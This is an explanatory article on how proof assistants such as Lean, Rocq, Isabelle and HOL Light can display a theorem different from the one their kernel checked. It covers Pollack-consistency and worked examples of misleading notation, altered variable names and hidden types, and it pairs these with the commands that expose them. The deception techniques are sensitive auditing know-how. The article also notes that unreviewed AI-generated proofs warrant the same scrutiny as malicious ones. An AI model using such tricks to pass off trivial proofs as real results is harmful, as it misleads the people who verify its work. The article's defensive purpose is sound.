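# When a proof assistant displays a theorem other than the one it proved

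## What does a proof assistant check, and what does it show?

A proof assistant, or prover, is a program that checks formal statements and proofs written by people or machines. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light are well-known examples. Mathematicians use them for arguments too long or intricate for a referee to follow with confidence, and engineers use them to prove facts about software. They are useful because someone who trusts the checker does not need to read the proof.

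The user still has to read the theorem. She reads it as text, in a file or on a screen, but the proof assistant checked a term, which is a tree-shaped formula in the computer's memory. One piece of software turned text into that term, and another turned the term back into text. If either goes wrong, by accident or by someone's design, a sound proof of one theorem can appear on the screen as a proof of another.

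### From text to term

Lean's developers have documented each stage of the trip, so Lean is a convenient place to follow it. Take about the smallest theorem there is:

```
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`. The proof comes after the `:=`. Here it is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which proves that a thing equals itself.

The parser comes first. It turns the string of characters into a syntax tree, and to do so it looks up each symbol in a table that users can extend. Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Interacting with Lean* gives the two entries that matter here:

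```
infixl:65 " + " => HAdd.hAdd
infix:50  " = " => Eq
```

The numbers set how tightly each symbol binds. Since 65 is higher than 50, the parser groups the line as (2 + 2) = 4, not 2 + (2 = 4). The names after the arrows are the functions the symbols stand for, so the line amounts to `Eq (HAdd.hAdd 2 2) 4`, equality applied to a sum and a number.

The text `2 + 2 = 4` doesn't specify which 2 it means. Lean has a natural number 2 and an integer 2, and its `+` works on both. Elaboration turns source text into a full term by filling in whatever the author left out. The Lean community's *Overview* of the process lists the usual gaps: the types of variables, the meaning of overloaded symbols such as `+`, unwritten arguments, and conversions between types. Without other context, Lean interprets the numbers in `2 + 2 = 4` as natural numbers.

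Lean's elaborator sometimes interprets a line using more than the characters on it. In *Can't express 2 + 2 + 4?*, Marvin (2026), a newcomer, defined a proposition as `2 + 2 = 4` and got an error. The characters were fine, but something in his setting had caused Lean to treat the numeral 2 as belonging to a type built from N and P, for which it had no numerals. The elaborator also uses the rest of an expression to interpret a symbol. In a thread on the Lean community's chat server, the Lean Zulip (2025), a user found that an equation mixing natural numbers and an integer worked with `+` but failed with `HAdd.hAdd`, the function that `+` stands for. With `+`, Lean had detected the integer at the far end of the expression and inserted two conversions to make the types match.

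By design, the meaning of a line of Lean source text depends on everything above it in the file and everything the file imports. Lean handles a file one command at a time. As the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains, each command can extend the syntax, add definitions, or change which names the next command can use. Lean then parses and elaborates the next command in that altered state.

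For `2 + 2 = 4` on the natural numbers, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* shows what elaboration produces. The displayed form is the first line below, and under it stands the full term, drawn as a tree with a note beside each part:

```
2 + 2 = 4

Eq                                        an equation
├─ Nat                                    between natural numbers
├─ HAdd.hAdd                              left side: a sum
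│  ├─ Nat, Nat, Nat                       types of operands and result
│  ├─ instHAdd Nat instAddNat             what + means here
│  ├─ OfNat.ofNat Nat 2 (instOfNatNat 2)  first operand
│  └─ OfNat.ofNat Nat 2 (instOfNatNat 2)  second operand
└─ OfNat.ofNat Nat 4 (instOfNatNat 4)     right side
```

A function's arguments appear beneath it or after it on the same line. `Eq` takes a type, here `Nat` (the natural numbers), and then the two things it equates. `HAdd.hAdd` takes three types (left operand, right operand, result) and then a type-class instance, `instHAdd Nat instAddNat`, which Lean finds automatically and which makes `+` mean addition of natural numbers. Each numeral is a literal inside a function that interprets it as a member of `Nat`. Lean itself prints the full term as one long nested expression, which also includes universe levels, numbers that prevent paradoxes in the type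 theory and that a reader can mostly ignore. `Nat` appears eight times as an argument in the term but never in the display. The same equation on the integers would have `Int` in those places and different instances, but by default Lean would print the same short line.

(Lean's own vocabulary differs a little here. As the documentation reproduced on LeanSearch explains, Lean calls the elaborated object an `Expr` and uses "term" for a kind of syntax.)

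### What the kernel guarantees

The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that checks each inference and decides whether to accept a theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online guide to writing a checker, lists the parts of Lean's kernel as names, universe levels, expressions, declarations, an environment that maps names to declarations, and the operations needed to check them, but it does not list the parser or the printer.

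In Lean a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. To check a theorem, the kernel works out the type of the proof and tests whether it is the same, by definition, as the type in the declaration. The type of `rfl` is an equation with one thing on both sides, so for `two_plus_two` the kernel has to find out whether 2 + 2 and 4 are the same thing. Addition on the natural numbers works by recursion on the second number: n + 0 is n, and n + (m + 1) is (n + m) + 1. Applying the second rule twice and then the first gives

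2 + 2 → (2 + 1) + 1 → ((2 + 0) + 1) + 1 → (2 + 1) + 1,

which is 4. This puzzled participants at a Lean workshop in Berlin, and Rothgang (2024), in *Why is `2+2=4 := rfl`?*, took the question to the forum, where Johan Commelin described the kernel as unfolding the definition of `+` until the left-hand side turns out to be 4. For natural-number literals Lean has a faster route, but unfolding is the right picture. Rothgang's follow-up is instructive too. `n + 0 = n` goes through by `rfl` for any n, while its mirror image `0 + n = n` does not, because the recursion runs on the second number and there is nothing to unfold when that number is an unknown n. The two equations look equally obvious on the page, but only the definitions count.

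Proofs can reach the kernel in very different ways. In *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, the same equation has the proof `by decide`, which elaborates to a tiny term and leaves the kernel to compute that the equation is true. The Lean manual points out that a bug in a tactic, or proof-writing command, does not threaten soundness, because every tactic has to produce a term for the kernel to check.

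The kernel rejects a bad proof produced by a faulty tactic, but it can't detect when a faulty or manipulated elaborator produces a different *statement*, because it has nothing to compare the statement with. It never receives the characters `2 + 2 = 4`. If an author has attached some other operation to the plus sign, and the term that reaches the kernel is about that operation, the kernel will accept a valid proof about it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* states that a correct checker should never accept a proof of False from the standard axioms, but that a minimal one does nothing against declarations that are logically sound and "designed to fool a human operator".

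### From term back to text

Lean displays a theorem by generating text from its term alone. The Lean community's tutorial chapter on printing, *Extra*, explains that Lean keeps no record of the syntax a term came from. First, a delaborator (the reverse of the elaborator) turns the term into syntax, normally dropping the implicit arguments, which the prover fills in by itself. That removes every `Nat` and every instance from the example, leaving roughly `Eq (HAdd.hAdd 2 2) 4`. Next, rewriting rules called unexpanders restore the notation. People rarely write these by hand because, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Extending Lean's Output*, a command that introduces an operator creates the matching unexpander automatically. The one for `+` gives `2 + 2`, and the one for `=` gives `2 + 2 = 4`. A parenthesizer then adds brackets where useful (none here), and a formatter lays out the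 line.

Users can extend the delaborators and unexpanders just as they can extend the parser. As a toy example, the tutorial defines a function `foo` that returns 42 for every input, then registers a delaborator for `foo` that always produces the numeral 1. When a user then asks Lean about `foo 13`, Lean displays `1 : Nat`. The tutorial calls this "obviously not a good delaborator", since parsing and elaborating the 1 would not give back `foo 13`. The delaborator therefore fails the round trip, in which printing a term and parsing the result recovers the original term. Lean accepts it anyway. The logic is unaffected, since `foo 13` still equals 42 in the kernel.

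Turning on `pp.explicit` and `pp.universes` and turning off `pp.notation` makes Lean print the full term shown in the tree above, and `pp.all` does all of this at once. The developers' documentation of Lean's printer says that `pp.all` "should guarantee" that different terms get different text and that the text elaborates back to the same term, but this is a statement of intent about one non-default mode. The same documentation lists as still to be done a feature that would add detail to the ordinary display until its text elaborates back to the same term. Even the long form is text from a printer. A rawer setting, `pp.raw`, which came up on the Lean Zulip (2022), prints the variable in `0 + x` as `_uniq.23954`, Lean's internal label for what the author called `x`.

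### Pollack's two questions

Robert Pollack, a computer scientist then at the University of Aarhus, described this situation before Lean existed. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997), he imagines that someone hands over some computer files and announces a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He splits the question of what it would take to believe the proof into two parts.

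The question "Is it a theorem?" is whether the files really contain a derivation in the formal system, which a machine can check. For those who doubt the machine, Pollack's remedy is to run the derivation through one or more simple independent checkers, each small enough for a person to read and understand. Size matters because a program can be longer than the proofs it checks. Pollack passes on J Moore's remark that this was true of the prover NQTHM for years, so anyone who wanted to believe everything it had checked would have done better to read all the proofs than the program.

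"What theorem is it?" asks whether the formal statement means what people claim it means. No machine can answer that, since one side of the comparison, the informal claim, is not a formal object. A person has to judge, and Pollack thought that discussions of reliability sometimes overlooked this. He did make the job smaller. Once a trusted checker has accepted the derivation, the reader can skip the proof and all the lemmas inside it. She must still read:

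- the assumptions that the proof leaves outstanding;
- the formal statement;
- the definitions used in the statement, the definitions used in those, and so on down.

Lean has a command for each item. `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind a theorem, `#check` displays its statement, and `#print` displays a definition. Even for `two_plus_two` there are many definitions to read, because the full term contains seven named constants (`Eq`, `Nat`, `HAdd.hAdd`, `instHAdd`, `instAddNat`, `OfNat.ofNat` and `instOfNatNat`), each with its own definition or declaration. In practice nobody reads these. People trust them because they belong to a library that a large community uses. Pollack recommended this kind of shared library, with definitions that many mathematicians have checked and relied on.

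Pollack maintained that deciding what a formally proved theorem means is no harder than deciding what a theorem means in ordinary mathematics. That seems about right for the meaning of the statement, but a journal reader sees the author's own formula, while the user of a prover sees whatever the software printed. Pollack suggested using the trusted checker to print the parts that need reading, which means the printer has to be trusted too. He recognized this difficulty, writing that people read a concrete string while the checker works on an abstract tree. If we don't understand how the two are related, he wrote, we can't believe anything the checker reports, however reliable it is about trees. He complained that discussions of provers with small kernels often treated the kernel as the only critical part.

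Pollack argued that a prover, to be believable, must support an official syntax that is simple, formally explained, and possible both to parse and to print. Some tools of his day let users extend the syntax freely, or enter formulas with control keys and special editors in a form that no parser could read back. He accepted these features for building proofs or browsing libraries, as long as the prover also supported an official syntax. Freek Wiedijk later named a related property Pollack-consistency, which a prover has if its own printing and parsing never lead a user from a proved theorem to a false one.

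### Who gets misled, and where

Someone reading a source file sees the text before it is parsed, and can be misled because the imports and preceding lines determine what that text means. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for announcing proofs, warns that anyone can name a complicated statement `TheRiemannHypothesis`, or override the standard natural numbers or their operations and end up with something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The first check is to have Lean display the full term with `pp.all` on, and the second is to follow up the definitions it names.

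An editor gives the user more information but also more to trust. Hovering over a name or typing `#check` shows text from the printer, with the omissions and rewritings already described. VS Code also puts a blue double check mark in the margin beside a proved theorem. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the mark means that Lean has elaborated the statement using the syntax and type-class instances in the current file and its imports, and that the kernel has accepted a proof of the elaborated statement. This answers Pollack's first question but not the second, and the chapter keeps the two separate. It advises readers who are unsure what a theorem means to investigate the statement and every definition it refers to, especially custom notation and type classes. It considers the check marks enough for everyday work among honest authors, but it classes unreviewed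 AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, for which it recommends stronger measures.

Web readers are in the worst position to check a theorem, because a page is a copy that they cannot query. Lean's website has a leaderboard where people submit proofs written by AI models, and the page for one easy starter problem, *2 + 2 = 4*, shows the theorem twice. The source reads `(2 : Nat) + 2 = 4`, while the goal beside it, which comes from the printer, reads `2 + 2 = 4`. A blog post that copied only the goal would omit `Nat`, which specifies that the numbers are natural numbers. Web pages can also leave out whole definitions. The online documentation of Lean's printer repeatedly replaces them with a notice that one or more equations "did not get rendered due to their size". To find out what the theorem on such a page states, readers have to load the source into Lean and display the term, but the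 result is again text from a printer. To avoid relying on a printer, they need a program that compares the theorem with a reference statement from someone they trust.

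## What is Pollack-consistency, and how does a prover fail it?

Freek Wiedijk presented Pollack-consistency at a 2010 workshop on user interfaces for theorem provers. His paper *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) shows how some well-known provers fail it.

A user can test a prover's display by proving a theorem, copying the text on the screen, entering it as a new statement and comparing the resulting term with the original. The parser stands in for a human reader who knows the prover's language.

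### Two conditions on printing and parsing

Write print(t) for the text that a prover displays for a term t, and parse(s) for the term that it builds from a text s, with elaboration included. The round-trip condition is:

parse(print(t)) = t, for every term t.

Pollack-consistency is weaker. It concerns only theorems, and it rules out only one outcome:

if t is a theorem, then parse(print(t)) is not a falsehood.

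A falsehood here means a statement whose negation the prover can prove. In a Pollack-inconsistent prover, someone can prove a theorem, copy the displayed text, and then prove the negation of the copied statement. The logic may still be consistent, because the kernel never accepts a proof of the copied statement.

Pollack-consistency is not the same condition as the round trip, though people sometimes use Wiedijk's term for the latter. Ken Kubota, who wrote a small proof checker called R0, described Pollack-consistency on the HOL and Isabelle mailing lists as a system "being able to correctly parse formulas that it printed itself".

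If the kernel is sound, the round-trip condition implies Pollack-consistency. If the display of a theorem t parses back to t, then refuting the parsed text would refute t. The prover would then have proved both t and its negation, which is impossible with a sound kernel.

A prover can be Pollack-consistent even if printing a term and parsing the result does not always return the same term. The parser might reject the printed text, in which case no falsehood comes back, or it might return a different term that does no harm. For example, the function `foo` from the Lean tutorial returns 42 for every input. Suppose the printer shows `foo 13` as `42`. The theorem `foo 13 = 42` then appears as `42 = 42`, and `foo` is missing when Lean parses the text. The round trip has failed, but the statement is still true because the printer replaced a term with its equal. The tutorial's own printing rule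 shows `foo 13` as `1`, so the same theorem appears as `1 = 42`. Lean can refute that at once, so this rule breaks Pollack-consistency as well as the round trip.

The round-trip condition also guarantees that no two terms share a display. If print(s) and print(t) are the same text, parsing that text must return both s and t, so they are the same term. Pollack-consistency allows two terms to share a display, provided that no theorem becomes something false when it is printed and parsed.

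The proviso that the kernel be sound matters in practice. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), Mark Adams examined the trustworthiness of the main provers, chiefly HOL Light. HOL Light stores the name of each constant as text, and in the versions he examined, a proof script (an OCaml program) could alter that text in place. Adams wrote a script that took the theorem `T` (truth), changed the first letter of the stored name to `F` (falsehood), and gave the altered theorem to a kernel rule together with the equation `F = F`. This rule derives the right-hand side of an equation from the equation and its left-hand side. The script then changed the name back, which left a genuine theorem whose statement was `F`.

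HOL Light displayed that theorem as `F`, which parses back to the same term. Although this round trip succeeds and the printer is not at fault, Pollack-consistency fails because a theorem has come back as a falsehood.

### A theorem about a type with one element

The best-known way for a prover to fail Pollack-consistency requires no tampering. In the versions of HOL Light that Adams examined, the printer never showed types, so a theorem about one particular type could look like a theorem about all types. Adams gave the example of a type with a single element.

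Let `U` be a type whose only element is `u`. In HOL Light's notation `!` means "for all", `?` means "there exists", `~` means "not", and a colon attaches a type. The statement

```
!(x:U) (y:U). x = y
```

is a theorem, because x and y both have to be `u`. Without its types it appears as

```
!x y. x = y
```

Now enter that text as a new statement. The parser has to give x and y types, and the only clue is the equals sign, which requires both sides to have the same type. It therefore gives them a type variable, a placeholder that stands for any type whatever:

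```
!(x:A) (y:A). x = y
```

The statement has become a claim that no type has more than one element. Substituting the natural numbers, `num`, for `A`, 0 for x and 1 for y gives `0 = 1`, which refutes it.

The original theorem doesn't have to mention an odd type like `U`. An ordinary example is `?(x:num) (y:num). ~(x = y)`, which says that there are two different natural numbers. Without types it becomes `?x y. ~(x = y)`, which the parser reads as a claim that every type has at least two elements, and `U` refutes that claim. `!(x:num). x = x` loses its type in the same way and also becomes a claim about every type, but that claim is true.

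A user can expose the problem by parsing the displayed text and having the prover check whether the result is the same term as the theorem's statement. She can also take the statement apart with HOL Light's functions and look at the type attached to x. Neither method is convenient for a long theorem.

Printing every type would solve the problem but make statements harder to read. Adams printed the statement that x < y implies x ≤ y for natural numbers in ordinary notation, which took one line, and in HOL Light's primitive syntax with every type written out, which took six. He thought auditors working from the primitive form would be much slower and make mistakes of their own.

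A printer can usually show fewer types. In the example, `!(x:U) y. x = y` is enough, since the equals sign forces y to have the same type as x. *Type Annotations with Roundtrip Property* (Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2026) gives the general theory for the kind of terms that Isabelle uses, with proofs checked in Isabelle itself. It defines a printing as correct if the most general way of filling in the missing types is unique and gives back the original term. By this definition, `!x y. x = y` is not a correct printing of the theorem about `U`, because the most general way of filling in its types uses a type variable where the theorem has `U`.

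### A variable with a misleading name

Types are only one of the things that can go missing. HOL Light's kernel identifies a variable by its type and its name, and in the versions that Adams examined the name could be any string of characters at all. He exploited this with a few lines of script, shown here with a comment on each:

```
let v1 = mk_var ("x",`:num`) in          (* a number called x *)
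let v2 = mk_var ("!y. y",`:num`) in      (* a number called "!y. y" *)
let tm = mk_exists (v1, mk_eq (v2,v1)) in (* some x equals v2 *)
EXISTS (tm,v2) (REFL v2);;               (* v2 = v2, so such an x exists *)
```

HOL Light replied with

```
|- ?x. !y. y = x
```

where `|-` marks a theorem. Anyone who knows the notation will read this as "there is an x such that every y equals x". Adams had proved something trivial, that some number x is equal to the number called `!y. y`. The five characters `!y. y` are a single name, and the printer put them on the screen unchanged, where they look like a quantifier followed by a variable.

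A theorem with an unbound variable holds for every value of that variable, so the kernel in effect accepted "for every v there is an x equal to v". The display swaps "for every" and "there is", a classic mistake in elementary logic, and gives "there is an x equal to every v". Printing types wouldn't help, since `?(x:num). !y. y = x` would still look like a claim that only one natural number exists.

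HOL Light's function `frees` reveals the trick by listing the unbound variables in the statement. The displayed formula appears to have none, because `?` binds x and `!` binds y, but the actual term has one, named `!y. y`.

Adams meant this example as a demonstration, but he argued that something similar could happen by accident. Users of HOL Light write their own proof-finding routines, and a careless routine might generate variables with irregular names, or with names that already belong to constants. These variables could end up in a final theorem or in a definition it depends on. Adams had in mind projects like Flyspeck, the formal proof, completed in 2014, of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. The main part ran to about 450,000 lines of script. Around ten outside contributors received cash bounties for accepted proofs, which could include their own routines.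 Adams advised auditors to assume malicious intent rather than argue that an honest mistake was unlikely.

### Which provers fail?

Wiedijk's paper predates Lean, so he tested other systems. Adams cites his examples from HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq (now Rocq), and Mizar, which is based on set theory. Kubota wrote that Wiedijk had put HOL Light's parsing and printing "on the rack".

Adams comments only briefly on the four provers, except for HOL Light. He found that Isabelle2014 shared some of HOL Light's trouble with irregular and overloaded names. He described Coq 8.4's display as ambiguous in various situations and said Mizar's had similar problems to the others. These versions are old, and their faults may since have been fixed. But Adams was writing six years after Wiedijk's workshop talk, and he remarked that outsiders might be surprised that most provers had known trustworthiness problems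 that their developers allowed to persist.

Pollack complained that people treat the kernel as the only critical part of a prover, and this habit may be part of the explanation. Adams distinguished a prover's logical core, which contains the kernel and the initial theory, from its core system, which also includes basic functions such as the parser and the printer. For HOL Light he counted 900 lines in the logical core and 2,300 in the core system, so someone who relies on what HOL Light displays relies on more than twice as much code as someone who relies only on its logic. For Coq 8.4 his totals are about 13,000 and 47,000 lines.

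HOL Light's scripts are ordinary programs, and Adams pointed out that nothing prevented a script from installing a bogus printer. A proof that the original printer and parser satisfy the round-trip condition would not cover the replacement. In such a prover, Pollack-consistency has to hold after every script the user loads, not just when the program starts.

### A printer and a parser that are wrong together

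So far the parser has stood in for the reader, which works as long as both interpret the text in the same way. Adams objected that they might not. In February 2017, replying to Kubota on the mailing list, he wrote that Wiedijk's properties were all desirable but did not fully address what he called faithfulness. A prover could print "true" as "false" and "false" as "true", then swap them back when parsing.

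It is easy to see that such a prover passes. Let swap be the operation that exchanges the two words wherever they occur in a text, so that doing it twice changes nothing. The new printer displays swap(print(t)), and the new parser applies swap before it does anything else. The round trip is then

parse(swap(swap(print(t)))) = parse(print(t)) = t.

This prover satisfies the round-trip condition if the original did, and it is Pollack-consistent if the original was. But it displays the theorem that no number is less than itself, `!x. x < x <=> F`, as `!x. x < x <=> T`, where `<=>` means that both sides have the same truth value. A reader will conclude that every number is less than itself.

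The calculation doesn't depend on those two words. Any reversible substitution would pass in the same way, even one that turned every formula into gibberish. The round trip can show that a display encodes the term unambiguously, but not that the code is the one the reader knows.

The test detects the swap if only the printer or only the parser makes it. Suppose the printer is correct but the parser reads `True` as falsehood and `False` as truth. The theorem `True` then displays correctly but parses as a falsehood, so the prover is Pollack-inconsistent. Someone seems to have had roughly this case in mind in an Isabelle mailing-list thread with Matthias Schmalz, where Ramana Kumar answered a remark about parsing "False" as "True" by recommending Wiedijk's paper. The recommendation fits a parser that is wrong on its own, but not Adams's pair, in which both programs make the swap.

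A display can also mislead in more ordinary ways than by exchanging truth and falsehood. Adams noted that some provers let users configure how tightly operators bind and how they group. By the usual convention, 8 - 4 - 2 means (8 - 4) - 2, which is 2. Suppose someone sets subtraction to group from the right in both the parser and the printer. The true statement `8 - (4 - 2) = 6` no longer needs its brackets, so it appears as `8 - 4 - 2 = 6`. The parser follows the same setting and restores the correct grouping, so parsing the text again doesn't reveal the problem. The reader needs either a display with every bracket written out or the list of operator settings.

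Kubota tried out the truth-and-falsehood scenario in R0. He loaded R0's standard definitions, gave truth a second name, `MYDEF`, and entered a command that mentioned `MYDEF`. R0 displayed the command as `§= T`. He then removed the definitions of `T` and `F` and gave the name `F` to the formula that had previously defined truth. When he repeated the command, R0 displayed it as `§= F`. The formula behind `MYDEF`, the printer and the parser had not changed. Since `F` now named that formula, entering `F` would give the same formula back.

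He could do this only by starting R0 with a special option, `--allow-definition-removal`. Normally, R0 reports an error when someone tries to remove a definition. Kubota had added this restriction in response to Adams's notion of faithfulness, and it protects readers who load definitions they trust before anything else. Not all later provers and libraries can be so strict. Kubota thought that protection against a malicious user was probably achievable only in less interactive systems, such as R0 and HOL Zero, the prover Adams designed with these problems in mind.

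### What each property promises a reader

Faithful printing means showing a term as what it means. It can fail when both of Wiedijk's conditions hold, and it can hold when they fail:

| What the kernel accepted | Display | Same term comes back? | Falsehood comes back? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `!(x:num). x = x` | `!x. x = x` | no | no | no, the type is missing |
| `!(x:U) (y:U). x = y` | `!x y. x = y` | no | yes | no |
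| `8 - (4 - 2) = 6`, with subtraction grouping from the right | `8 - 4 - 2 = 6` | yes | no | no |
| `!x. x < x <=> F`, with truth and falsehood exchanged in both programs | `!x. x < x <=> T` | yes | no | no |
| `F`, obtained by altering a stored name | `F` | yes | yes | yes |

Pollack-consistency is the weakest guarantee. If a reader copies a theorem from the screen and uses it as a statement elsewhere in the same session, the result won't be refutable. It may still be a different statement, perhaps a stronger one that nobody has proved. The guarantee also helps little with open problems. If a display turned a trivial theorem into the text of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody could show today that the displayed statement was false.

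The round-trip condition would rule that out, because the text would have to parse to the trivial theorem. When the condition holds, the display contains everything needed to recover the term, as long as the definitions and settings stay the same. Developers can also test it by machine. Kubota went beyond single formulas and had R0 print whole proofs in a form that it could check again. His test command runs all the proofs, uses the output as input for a second run, and stops if a proof fails or the two outputs differ. Passing this test is good evidence that the proofs in R0's collection survive the round trip, but it doesn't guarantee the same for every formula someone might construct.

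No program can test for faithfulness, for the same reason that none can answer Pollack's question "What theorem is it?". But faithfulness concerns symbols instead of whole theorems, so it is easier for a person to check. If the round trip holds, she can check the meaning of each symbol and the grouping rules once, then rely on them in every formula, provided that nobody can change them afterwards. Otherwise she has to check them again for each file she loads.

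Even this doesn't ensure that readers see the text correctly. The verifier Metamath Zero keeps the statements of theorems in a plain, readable file, separate from the proofs. But *Metamath Zero* (2019) notes that users still have to trust the computer to show the file faithfully and the reader to understand it.

A faithful display can also be short on content. The final theorem of Flyspeck's main part, as Adams reproduces it, is

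```
|- import_tame_classification /\ the_nonlinear_inequalities
   ==> the_kepler_conjecture
```

where `/\` means "and" and `==>` means "implies". There is nothing wrong with the printing. But a reader learns from it only that one named statement follows from two others, and the whole of the mathematics is in the definitions. The two assumptions are themselves large results, which the project established separately, one with a program generated in Isabelle and the other in about 600 further HOL Light sessions.

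HOL Light can list its axioms and the definitions of its constants, but according to Adams it kept no record of how users had defined new types. So even if HOL Light displayed the type, as in `!(x:U) y. x = y`, a reader would have had to search the proof scripts to find out that `U` has only one element.

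## How can user-defined notation make one theorem look like another?

A notation declaration tells a prover that some arrangement of symbols stands for a term. Few people would read a long theory written as nested function calls, so every major prover lets its users declare notation. Ullrich and de Moura (2020) put the same declaration in several provers side by side. Programming-language researchers write Γ ⊢ e : τ for "in the context Γ, the expression e has type τ". Someone who has already defined that relation attaches the symbols to it like this:

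```
Notation "Ctx ⊢ E : T" := (Typing Ctx E T).     (* Rocq *)
notation typing ("_ ⊢ _ : _")                   (* Isabelle *)
```

The prover must be able to parse the new notation, but it can't check whether the symbols suit the term. An author can attach `<` or `=` to almost any term that can take two arguments.

### What a declaration changes

In Rocq, a `Notation` command normally changes both parsing and printing. For example, the manual's chapter on syntax extensions shows that `Check (and True True)` prints `True /\ True : Prop`. A notation marked `only parsing` can mislead someone reading the source file but doesn't change Rocq's output, while one marked `only printing` can make the output misleading but doesn't change how Rocq parses the source.

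Isabelle offers the same choice with `notation (input)` and `notation (output)`. It also has two lower-level commands, `syntax`, which adds a grammatical form, and `translations`, which gives rules for rewriting it. The arrow in each rule shows whether it applies when reading (`⇀`), printing (`↽`), or both (`⇌`).

A Lean `notation` always changes how Lean reads input, but it changes how Lean prints terms only under certain conditions. According to the *Notations* chapter of the Lean reference manual, Lean generates an unexpander (a rule that restores the notation in output) if the notation expands to a function from the global environment applied to arguments, and each placeholder occurs exactly once. Lean then uses the notation "at every opportunity", even for terms written without it.

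Because of the condition about placeholders, a notation that discards one of its terms has no unexpander, so `#check` shows only what the notation expands to. The chapter defines such a notation, `ignore`, which takes two terms and discards the first. `#eval ignore (2 + "whatever") 5` prints 5, even though adding a number to text makes no sense, because Lean never elaborates the first term. Someone could redefine "and" the same way, so that `A ∧ B` in the source means only `B`. A reader of the file would see two claims where the author had proved one, but `#check` would show `B` alone.

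Proof assistants also differ in where a notation declaration applies. In Lean it applies in every file that imports the declaring file, directly or indirectly. A `scoped` notation applies only where its namespace is open, and a `local` one ends with the current section. In Rocq a notation declared inside a section disappears when the section closes. Outside a section, `local` confines it to its module, and without `local` it is available to other files that import the module. An Isabelle theory inherits the notation of the theories it imports, and `no_notation` removes it. So in all three, the line that gives a symbol its meaning may be in a file the reader never opened.

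### One trivial theorem in each prover

In Rocq, a single line is enough to prove that there is a largest number:

```
Notation "x < y" := (le y x).

Theorem largest : exists m, forall n, n < m.
Proof. exists 0. induction n; constructor; assumption. Qed.
```

The function `le` is the library's "less than or equal to", and the notation swaps its arguments, so `n < m` now stands for m ≤ n. The theorem says that some number m is at most every number n, which is true of 0. The new notation beats the standard one because Rocq interprets a symbol by the most recently opened scope (a named group of notations) or the most recent notation outside any scope. When it prints, it likewise prefers the latest of the notations that match a term. So `Check largest` should display

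```
largest : exists m : nat, forall n : nat, n < m
```

This text says that some number exceeds every number, itself included.

The declaration also affects existing theorems. The library's `le_n` states that n ≤ n, but Rocq should now display it as `forall n : nat, n < n`, because the printer uses only the term, which matches the new notation.

A reader can find the misleading notation with `Locate "<"`, which lists each notation containing the symbol, its expansion, the file and line where it was declared, and which interpretation is the default. To see the theorem without notations, she can enter `Unset Printing Notations` and repeat the `Check`, which should now give `ex (fun m : nat => forall n : nat, le m n)`. She can also disable only this notation with `Disable Notation "x < y" := (le y x)`, and the theorem should then appear with `m <= n`.

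A Lean version needs one more ingredient:

```
def Related (_a _b : Nat) : Prop := True

notation:50 (priority := high) a:51 " = " b:51 => Related a b

theorem strange (n : Nat) : n = n + 1 := trivial
```

`Related` holds between any two numbers by definition. After the second command, two notations match `n = n + 1`, and both consume the same amount of text. Lean breaks such a tie by priority, so it uses the new one. Without `(priority := high)`, Lean would try both and report an ambiguity because both make sense. The expansion applies a global function and mentions `a` and `b` once each, so it meets the conditions for an unexpander, and `#check strange` should display `strange (n : Nat) : n = n + 1`. `#print axioms strange` would correctly report no axioms, since the proof uses none.

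Running `set_option pp.notation false in #check strange` turns off the unexpanders, so the statement should print as `Related n (HAdd.hAdd n 1)`. `#print Related` then shows that the relation is `True` for all arguments.

For Isabelle, consider a notation that affects printing alone:

```
definition rel :: "nat ⇒ nat ⇒ bool" where "rel a b = True"
notation (output) rel (infix "=" 50)
lemma collapse: "rel a b" by (simp add: rel_def)
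```

The lemma's source contains `rel`, but `thm collapse`, the usual command for displaying a theorem, should print `?a = ?b`. The question marks mean that any values will do, so the displayed theorem appears to mean that any two numbers are equal. The command `ML_val ‹Thm.prop_of @{thm collapse}›` shows the term as a data structure in ML, the language Isabelle is written in, with the constant's full name, including its theory. Removing the notation with `no_notation (output) rel (infix "=" 50)` makes `thm` print `rel ?a ?b`.

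The Isabelle example violates Pollack-consistency. The declaration didn't change the parser, so if the reader copies `a = b` into a new lemma, Isabelle parses it as a real equation, which she can refute with 0 and 1. The Rocq and Lean examples pass the same test, as does Adams's prover, which swaps truth and falsehood in both parsing and printing. The Rocq and Lean examples fail only when someone pastes the text into a clean file, where the notation isn't in effect.

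### Overloading

None of the three examples could happen by accident, but overloading, where one symbol has several meanings, misleads even people who are trying to be clear.

Rocq groups notations into scopes, and its manual gives the example of a symbol `#` that means `true` in one scope and `false` in another. With the first scope open, `f #` elaborates to `f true`. After `Open Scope F_scope`, the same characters elaborate to `f false`. The author of a file may have opened a scope hundreds of lines earlier, or an imported module may have opened it, since `Open Scope` outside a section also applies in importing files by default.

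Later in the same example, the manual attaches scopes to the type `bool`, after which `Check #` prints `true` but `Check # : bool` prints `false`. The annotation changes the value even though it repeats the type Rocq had already inferred, because Rocq interprets an annotated expression in the scopes attached to the annotation's type. This is easy to miss because most people add annotations to make a line clearer. Here both notations for `#` are parsing-only, so Rocq prints the actual values, and a single `Check` shows which one an expression stands for.

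An ordinary symbol can have several meanings. When the manual disables every notation containing `+`, Rocq lists five: addition of natural numbers, a second addition defined in an earlier example, and three ways of combining types or propositions. Import order also matters, because importing a module again redeclares its notations and makes them the most recent. An extra import line can therefore change how Rocq displays an unedited theorem.

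Even numerals are notation in Rocq. The `Number Notation` command takes one function for reading numerals and another for printing them. In the documentation's base-three example, Rocq prints the term `x3p2 (x3p1 x0)` as `12`. Here `x0` is zero, `x3p1` triples and adds one, and `x3p2` triples and adds two, so the term represents 3 × (3 × 0 + 1) + 2, which is five. `Check` prints the type `radix3` after the numeral, but inside a longer statement the reader might see only `12`. `Set Printing All` shows the constructors. The documentation lists errors for functions of the wrong type but no check that the printing function reverses the reading function, so an author could apparently supply two that disagree.

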